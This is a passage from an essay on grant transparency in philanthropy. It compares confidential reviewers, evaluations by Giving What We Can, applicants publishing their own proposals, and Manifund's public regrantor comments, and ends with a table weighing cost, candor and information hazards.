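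Open Philanthropy came close to this with its outside reviews of MIRI's papers, but the reviewers assessed MIRI's research rather than Open Philanthropy's reasoning, and did so before the grant decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has named most of its evaluators without publishing their reasons.

Independent reviewers are hard to find. Anyone who knows enough to judge Ortiz's experiment may know her, or may want money from the same funder. The public also sees only the reviewers' verdict, and has little reason to trust it if the funder can drop a reviewer who is too critical. Letting reviewers publish their overall findings without the funder's approval would help, as long as they kept the details private.

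### Advisers who see the private files

In 2023 Giving What We Can did something similar for donors, examining funders' private documents as well as their public pages to decide which funders to recommend. It spent about ten working days on each, much of it on planning and correspondence.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the Long-Term Future Fund. It found that the fund attracted high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and needed more money. The researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. But they thought the fund could significantly improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning," and that it was slow to answer applicants. They blamed both problems mainly on the difficulty of keeping up with applications. The finding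 about records matters for every form of disclosure, because a fund can't show reviewers, advisers or the public reasons it never recorded.

According to Townsend's report on Longview's fund, then called the Longtermism Fund, the researchers read nearly all of the internal case for several of the fund's grants. For the others, they read only what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some considerations. Longview had also removed some sensitive details. They saw only one grant that staff had thoroughly considered and then refused, so they could say little about how Longview rejects applicants. They looked for serious gaps in the reasoning for one technical grant and found none, but had to take most of its key premises on trust.

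Townsend's team found that Longview's internal documents, which donors couldn't see, almost always covered a grant's possible downsides, but the fund's public reports didn't. For example, The Longtermism Fund (2023) described a $220,000 grant to a project testing AI models but left out staff's concerns. Townsend mostly blamed Giving What We Can, which had written the reports. The organization had also started the fund and chosen Longview to run it, a conflict of interest that Townsend disclosed. He acknowledged that readers would have to trust his team's judgment "to a significant extent."

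Donors can also misread a recommendation. One forum user had assumed from Giving What We Can's messages that its researchers had vetted the Long-Term Future Fund about as thoroughly as GiveWell. Townsend replied that the quality of recommendations varied with the quality of charity evaluation in each field. His team had recommended the best options it knew of, and donors couldn't tell from the label how strong the evidence was.

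There is some evidence that evaluation leads funders to improve. Giving What We Can declined to recommend Animal Charity Evaluators' grants program in 2023, then found in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) that the program had improved substantially on many of Giving What We Can's main concerns. The evaluation did not prompt every change, however. In a response included in the report, the charity's staff said they had decided to revise one of their scores before the evaluation.

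A private evaluation also goes out of date. Giving What We Can's 2025 evaluation round covered only global health, so donors to the Long-Term Future Fund were still relying on the 2023 findings when the fund announced its closure.

### Applicants who publish their own applications

1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that campaigns for medical trials in which volunteers agree to be infected, published its proposal to Open Philanthropy with minor redactions. This took almost none of the funder's time. It let readers see what the group had promised and gave future applicants an example of a proposal.

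Readers of a published grant application couldn't see what Open Philanthropy thought of it. If Ortiz published her application, donors would learn about her planned experiment but not that a referee found the planted errors too easy. Lee Park could learn more from her application than from a database entry, but he still wouldn't know that his own was rejected for repeating old experiments.

Someone from 1Day Sooner thought it would probably be good for Open Philanthropy to publish applications by default, but warned that many groups, especially advocacy groups, would write less frankly. Publishing only some would also draw attention to the controversial areas where the funder held applications back. When another applicant posted a detailed application, a reader worried that first-time applicants would think every application had to take that long.

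### Regrantors who comment in public

Manifund makes applications public, and its regrantors give their reasons under their own names in comments on the project's page. Manifund (2025) argued that this gives grantees a public track record and shows the community what kinds of work people respect.

By mid-2026, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to its dashboard *Where regrantors give*. For the eight largest projects of the 2025 round, the dashboard lists 25 contributions by individual regrantors and shows a comment for 19 of them. The six contributions without a comment total about $65,000 of $1.1 million. The comments vary widely in depth. Richard Ngo explained his $100,000 grant to Apart Research, a research and training group, in one sentence. Lauren Mangla disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone Infrastructure, to which she gave $50,000.

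Public comments can help grantees raise more money. Four regrantors gave $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Its co-founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and that he was fairly sure this had helped the group get later grants. His group benefited from the grants, which may color his opinion, but it fits the argument that rationales are most useful to other funders.

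In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker wrote that "not wanting to look dumb publicly" was one of the pressures that made him question his decisions more than he had when giving privately. He was reassured to see other regrantors endorse or defer to his reasoning, but this may also mean that seemingly independent support in later comments partly repeats the first comment.

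Writing up grants in public takes time. Manifund wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. If 13 regrantors each spent five hours a month for the 15 months of the 2025 round, they spent 975 hours in total, or just under seven hours on each of the 146 grants.

Manifund has also reviewed its own grants. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked three that he liked and three that he thought suited the program less well, and called his opinions low-confidence. One of the second three was $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a test of advanced AI models. The proposal was confidential, so even Richardson, who was working for Manifund, couldn't tell who would own the test or whether it would help companies build more capable AI.

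Richardson also questioned $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks had given to a project run by Hendrycks's own organization. He thought donors who valued that organization could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected to reviewing this grant because the project had launched only two weeks earlier, and suggested reviewing an older grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. A Manifund colleague said that some of the criticized grantees were "amazing" and deserved more money. The program depends on the people being reviewed, so reviewers need to be tactful, and readers should take that into account.

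Manifund took a different approach to raising money this year. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) lists some of its early successes, including the test that Hendrycks had suggested. Another is Timaeus, which later merged with a group that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Treating its early grant to Timaeus like a startup investment, Manifund calculated that $143,000 had grown to $7.6 million, more than all its regranting to date. But a later grant measures another funder's confidence, not how much safer AI has become. Richardson had also thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding.

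A donor who distrusts a list of successes can check it, because Manifund publishes the other grants too. Anyone could pick 30 of the 331 grants at random, read the comments and look up what happened.

### How the forms compare

The table assumes 200 grants a year, and all its entries except the hours are judgments. It omits published rubrics because they explain criteria rather than decisions.

| Form | Accountability | Donor guidance | Error correction | Staff time (hours) | Candor | Harm to others | Information hazards |
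|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationale for every grant | Strong | Strong | Moderate | 2,000 | Most pressure to soften | High | High without exceptions |
| Random sample of 20 | Strong for the fund as a whole | Weak for any one grant | Good for common errors | 200 | Less pressure | Low, but severe for a few | Low if staff can withhold some |
| Delayed publication | Moderate | Weak, often too late | Useful for later grants | 2,000 | Slightly less pressure | Moderate | Low for campaigns, high for dangerous methods |
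| Published odds | Moderate after many grants | Weak | Finds overconfidence, not its cause | 100 | Some pressure to pick safe numbers | Low if about the plan | Very low |
| Confidential reviewers | Depends on who picks them | Weak | Strong | 20, plus 120 for reviewers | Little pressure | Low | Low |
| Donor adviser with private access | Moderate | Good for choosing a fund, weak for projects | Moderate | Time to answer questions | Little pressure | Low | Low |
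| Applicant's own application | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, for the plan only | Almost none | Applicants may hold back | Low, since they choose | Low if they redact |
| Regranting with comments | Strong | Strong | Moderate | 1,300, including talks with grantees | Pressure to be kind and to agree | Moderate | Moderate |

Funders can combine these forms. Explaining a random sample of 20 grants and publishing odds for all 200 would take about 300 hours, and the odds would give outsiders a little information about the 180 unexplained grants. Confidential reviewers could read any sampled rationales that staff withheld and report whether staff had good reasons to withhold them.
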